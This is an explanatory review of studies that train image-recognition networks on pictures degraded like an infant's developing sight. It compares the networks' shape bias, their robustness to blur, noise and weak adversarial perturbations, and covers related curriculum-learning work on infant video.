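A newborn's sight is blurred, faint and almost colourless, and it takes years to reach adult quality. Networks usually train on sharp, full-colour pictures from start to finish. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether this difference helps explain why networks rely on texture and cope badly with distortion. They trained networks on photographs that at first looked roughly as they might to a newborn, then gradually became clearer. If this training works, it could make networks more robust without more photographs.

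Part of the motivation for this training comes from children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Even after surgery, some have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of a face are arranged. One proposed reason is that they missed the early stage of blurred sight, which might teach the brain to use overall shape. But these children also went without normal sight for a time, which could cause the same problem. Researchers can test the idea more cleanly in networks, because they can change the training images and keep everything else the same.

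### How the images change with age

Lu and colleagues collected measurements of human acuity (seeing fine detail), contrast sensitivity (seeing faint patterns) and colour vision from birth to age 25, and fitted curves to them. They then altered each training photograph to match the network's simulated age, which rose by one, two or four months with every pass through the photographs.

The program simulates visual acuity by blurring the photograph. Someone with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight can see from 600 feet. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the formula uses a blur of about 9 pixels to simulate 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels to simulate normal adult vision.

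For colour, the program mixes a greyscale copy of the photograph with the original:

image at age *t* = (1 − *S*) × greyscale image + *S* × full-colour image

Here *S* is colour sensitivity at age *t*, from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult. An orange pixel with values of 200 for red, 100 for green and 0 for blue has a grey value of about 120. When *S* is 0.25, the pixel becomes 140, 115 and 90, a brownish grey.

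Adjusting contrast takes more steps. The program breaks each picture down into wave patterns of light and dark, from broad waves that form large areas to fine ones that form details. It deletes the waves whose power is below a threshold and rebuilds the picture from the rest. The threshold is a fraction of the power of the strongest wave in that picture. In two of the three main versions of the schedule, this fraction starts at about one ten-thousandth. It then falls as human contrast sensitivity improves, and falls faster after a set age. Lu and colleagues found that strong waves mostly carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones mostly carry texture.

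They do not claim that the altered pictures show what an infant sees. A newborn may also get less information from such pictures than they contain. In *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, Mohapatra (2026) trained small networks on input passed through similar age-based filters. At the newborn stage, the network's signals carried no information about a toy's position, although a network trained directly on the same filtered input explained 57% of the variation in the toy's position.

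### Shape bias from a small training set

Most of the experiments used ResNet-50. Lu and colleagues tried different settings for the schedule and found that a stronger shape bias tended to come with lower accuracy. They chose one version that favoured accuracy, one that favoured shape, and one that balanced the two. The table shows results for two training sets, with accuracy measured on undistorted photographs.

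| Training schedule | Shape bias, 0.28 million images | Shape bias, 1.5 million images | Accuracy, 1.5 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.32 | 0.34 | 63.0% |
| Favouring accuracy | 0.73 | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| Balanced | 0.82 | 0.83 | 58.7% |
| Favouring shape | 0.94 | 0.90 | shown only in a graph |

With the smaller training set, the balanced version lost about 4.9% in accuracy and the version favouring accuracy lost almost none. For comparison, Huber and colleagues measured a shape bias of 0.88 in children aged 4 to 6 and 0.97 in adults.

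The schedule also raised shape bias in eight other network designs, including two vision transformers, and in networks that learned without labels. In the balanced ResNet-50, shape bias was strong after about ten passes through the training images, at a simulated age of 20 months, and it lasted as the images became clearer.

These results suggest that a childlike preference for shape does not require more images than a child sees. The smaller training set had 280,000 different photographs, fewer than any of Huber and colleagues' estimates for the youngest children. Over 300 passes, the network saw 84 million images, almost exactly the estimate for those children assuming they see one image per second. Unlike children, however, the network had a label for every photograph. Using five times as many photographs did not consistently strengthen the preference.

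The picture generator Imagen had already scored 99% for reliance on shape, above the result that Lu and colleagues describe as the strongest reported so far. Their result is still notable because they came close to Imagen's score with fewer than 2 million images, while Imagen had trained on hundreds of millions.

The scores may also slightly overstate how well the method works. Lu and colleagues chose the three versions partly by their shape bias, so the cue-conflict images were not an independent test. They report the median across 16 categories, which can hide low scores in a few of them.

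### Shapes hidden in scenes

A network can favour shape on cue-conflict images by using local pieces of outline, without recognising how they fit together. Lu and colleagues therefore tested the networks on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as a market or a forest, form the shape of an object. The set includes 16 shapes, among them a bicycle, a cat and a teapot, and 11 kinds of scene. The table shows how often each network identified the hidden shape.

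| Network | Hidden shapes named |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, schedule favouring shape | 36.21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.24% |
| ViT-L | 17.13% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 16.72% |
| ResNet-50, schedule favouring accuracy | 16.43% |
| GPT-4o | 15.17% |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs | 14.32% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 8.71% |

The network trained with the schedule that favoured shape most strongly did best. It named the scene instead in 20% of pictures, compared with about 60% for the other networks. But the version that kept its accuracy on ordinary photographs did no better than ViT-L or CLIP.

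The network trained on restyled photographs has a strong shape bias but recognised few hidden shapes. This supports Baker and colleagues' distinction between local pieces of contour and overall shape, and it means that a high shape bias alone does not show that a network uses the whole shape.

The comparison with Gemini and GPT-4o is less convincing. Lu and colleagues write that they told these models to look for the shape, but in the instructions they print, they only ask for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and don't mention anything hidden, so a model that named the scene had followed its instructions. They also give no human score on this measure, so 36% can't be compared directly with human performance.

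Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) describes a similar weakness, found when a team led by the neuroscientist Biyu He compared people with more than 200 networks. When the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses, people still recognised them easily, but most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail.

### Blur and other degradations

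Lu and colleagues compared their networks with people on one kind of distortion, Gaussian blur. The human results came from 20 people in an earlier study by Jang and Tong. As the blur increased, the standard network's accuracy dropped sharply, while the balanced network's roughly followed people's, for both objects and faces.

However, the schedule blurs its training photographs in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2018 that a network can match or beat people on a distortion it was trained on. Infants also get plenty of practice with blur, so the result may help explain why people cope with it. It does not show that the network generalises to new distortions as well as people do.

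The tests on 16 other types of degradation are better evidence of generalisation. Four were kinds of blur, but the rest included noise, rain, snow and missing pixels, which were not in the training schedule. At the highest strengths, the balanced network was about twice as accurate as the standard one on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on degraded image quality. In Geirhos and colleagues' networks, training on some kinds of noise had brought almost no improvement on new kinds. Removing weak waves during training may teach a network to ignore weak detail in general, including noise.

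But Lu and colleagues did not test people on these 16 degradations, so even a doubled score could still be far below human accuracy. They compared their networks with ones trained on hundreds of millions of images for shape bias, but not for distortion. In ap Verlag's *Kleine KI-Modelle sehen robuster*, Tim Kietzmann, who led the study, argues that robust vision depends on more than additional data, larger models and more computing power. The evidence for this is strong for shape bias but incomplete for distortion, because the study does not show how much extra data would have given the same gain.

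### Weak adversarial attacks

The schedule also helped against adversarial perturbations. Accuracy rose from 11% to 39% under the strongest version of projected gradient descent, a common attack, and from 17% to 40% under a simpler attack that changes the image in a single step.

These attacks were very weak. They could change each pixel value by at most 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the study's other settings suggest, that is about a quarter of one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 levels, so the 39% is not comparable with the robust accuracies of the best adversarially trained networks.

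Lu and colleagues also trained networks adversarially for comparison. Those networks did well against the computed attacks, but networks trained on the developmental schedule did better against random noise and took less than a quarter of the computing time to train. They call some of this noise a "black-box attack", though it is random rather than computed to mislead a particular network.

### Testing the order and each change separately

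Lu and colleagues tested whether the order of degraded images matters by also training networks with the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, the networks trained in developmental order had a clearly higher shape bias than those trained in random order, averaged over three training runs.

They report the size of this difference only in a graph, and only for shape bias, so the control does not show whether order matters for robustness. It also does not rule out that developmental order helps because training ends with clear pictures like those in the test, rather than because it begins with degraded ones. The shuffled schedule mixes clear and degraded pictures to the end.

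In the second control, Lu and colleagues trained one network on each of the seven possible combinations of the three changes, to separate their effects. The table compares four of these networks with the standard one.

| Changes included | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 0.34 |
| Blur | 0.41 |
| Blur and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Blur, colour and contrast | 0.85 |

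Contrast had by far the largest effect and also contributed most to robustness, while blur and colour helped mainly with some kinds of blur and with image compression. Most earlier work had concentrated on blur. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), for example, reports that training convolutional networks on blurred pictures and then sharp ones made them more robust to corruptions they had not trained on.

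The comparison between the three changes is not quite fair, because human measurements largely fixed the blur and colour at each age, while Lu and colleagues could adjust the starting contrast threshold and how fast it fell. They chose those settings partly by their effect on shape bias. The results are therefore good evidence that removing weak waves makes a network prefer shape, but weaker evidence that contrast matters most for infants. Other versions of the contrast filter gave similar results, including one that treated broad and fine patterns differently, as infant sight does.

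This explanation is also close to what Geirhos and colleagues found with restyled photographs. In both studies, the researchers made texture less useful during training, and the networks came to rely more on shape. Lu and colleagues add that the preference for shape can last even when texture gradually returns.

### Staged colour, sharpness and motion

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested more orders and measured robustness directly. Their networks learned without labels from videos that circle single objects, such as chairs and toy trains. Over 30 passes through the videos, the pictures went from nearly grey to full colour and from blurred to sharp, with the earliest stages lasting longest. The networks also learned to give neighbouring video frames similar internal descriptions, to imitate how an infant sees an object from gradually changing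 angles.

The researchers measured robustness with an error score on 15 kinds of corruption, where 100 equals AlexNet's error and lower is better. For colour alone, the ResNet's scores were:

- 84.8 when colour increased
- 87.3 when the stages were mixed at random
- 90.8 with full colour throughout
- 94.1 when colour decreased.

Combining colour, blur and motion lowered the score to 72.0, much better than any of the three alone.

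In a second experiment, networks trained on about 35,000 frames from one child's head camera. They spent the first 30 of 100 passes on staged or shuffled pictures and the rest on pictures with ordinary data augmentation, so that both groups finished training in a similar way. The table shows the results for a ResNet trained with SimCLR.

| Test | Staged start | Shuffled start | Standard training |
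|---|---|---|---|
| Frames from the child's video, accuracy | 63.0% | 56.3% | 54.9% |
| The same kind of frames, corrupted, error score | 77.1 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| ImageNet photographs, accuracy | 74.6% | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet photographs, corrupted, error score | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| Silhouettes, accuracy | 41.1% | 51.1% | 54.4% |

The staged start made this network more robust to corruption than the shuffled one, which suggests that the order of early training can matter even when training ends on ordinary pictures. The standard network is a less informative comparison because it also lacked the rule about neighbouring frames.

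Other results favour standard training. It was slightly more accurate on clean ImageNet photographs and clearly better on silhouettes, although the silhouette test is not very reliable because it had only three categories. Cai and colleagues describe their networks' shape bias as human-like, but it ranged from 19% to 45%. They did not include contrast, which had the largest effect in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but the two studies also used different training images and calculated shape bias differently.

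Shuffling sometimes made a model less accurate than standard training did. After training on videos of 50 kinds of object, one transformer was 80.2% accurate with a staged start, 80.4% with standard training and 16.8% with a shuffled start. Training evidently went wrong in the shuffled case, so the low score does not show how useful the developmental order is.

### Infant video from youngest to oldest

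An infant's surroundings, like its sight, change with age. According to Indiana University, head-camera video from the first months changes slowly and often shows faces, ceilings and other large, stable things. As infants learn to sit, reach and crawl, they see more objects, and their view changes faster.

In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues (2023) tested whether this natural order helps networks. They used about 40 hours of video from each of three age groups: 2 to 4 months, 6 to 8 months and 10 to 12 months. They trained networks on the groups from youngest to oldest, from oldest to youngest, or in a random mixture, always with the same number of samples. The main network learned by filling in hidden parts of short clips.

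The networks learned best when they began with the youngest infants' video. After the first stage alone, the network trained on this video did better than those trained on video from the oldest infants, adults or a mixture, so the benefit comes partly from the video itself and not only from its place in the sequence. The researchers attribute the advantage to the slow, simple scenes the youngest infants see.

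This is a different kind of order from the one Lu and colleagues tested, because the camera recorded every age group with the same sharpness. The tests also differed, since networks had to recognise actions, such as playing a flute, or the way a toy was moving, and the tests included no noisy or blurred photographs. The study is evidence that slow, simple video is a good start for learning from video, but it does not show that starting this way makes object recognition robust.

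### Many views as another explanation

Infants may come to use shape because they see objects from many viewpoints, rather than because their sight changes. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on simulated views from a moving animal. The networks relied first on colour and later on shape. Further experiments identified the cause as seeing many views of the same object, which an animal gets just by moving around.

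Lu and colleagues' networks learned from separate photographs, so seeing many successive views of one object can't be necessary for a strong shape bias. Imagen shows that gradually improving sight isn't necessary either. Children have both kinds of experience, and researchers could measure the effect of each by training networks on the same video with and without it. Testing those networks on the noisy pictures and eidolons that Huber and colleagues showed to children would reveal whether either kind of experience also helps with distortion. Eidolons would be especially informative, because children most clearly outperformed networks trained on far more images when shown eidolons.
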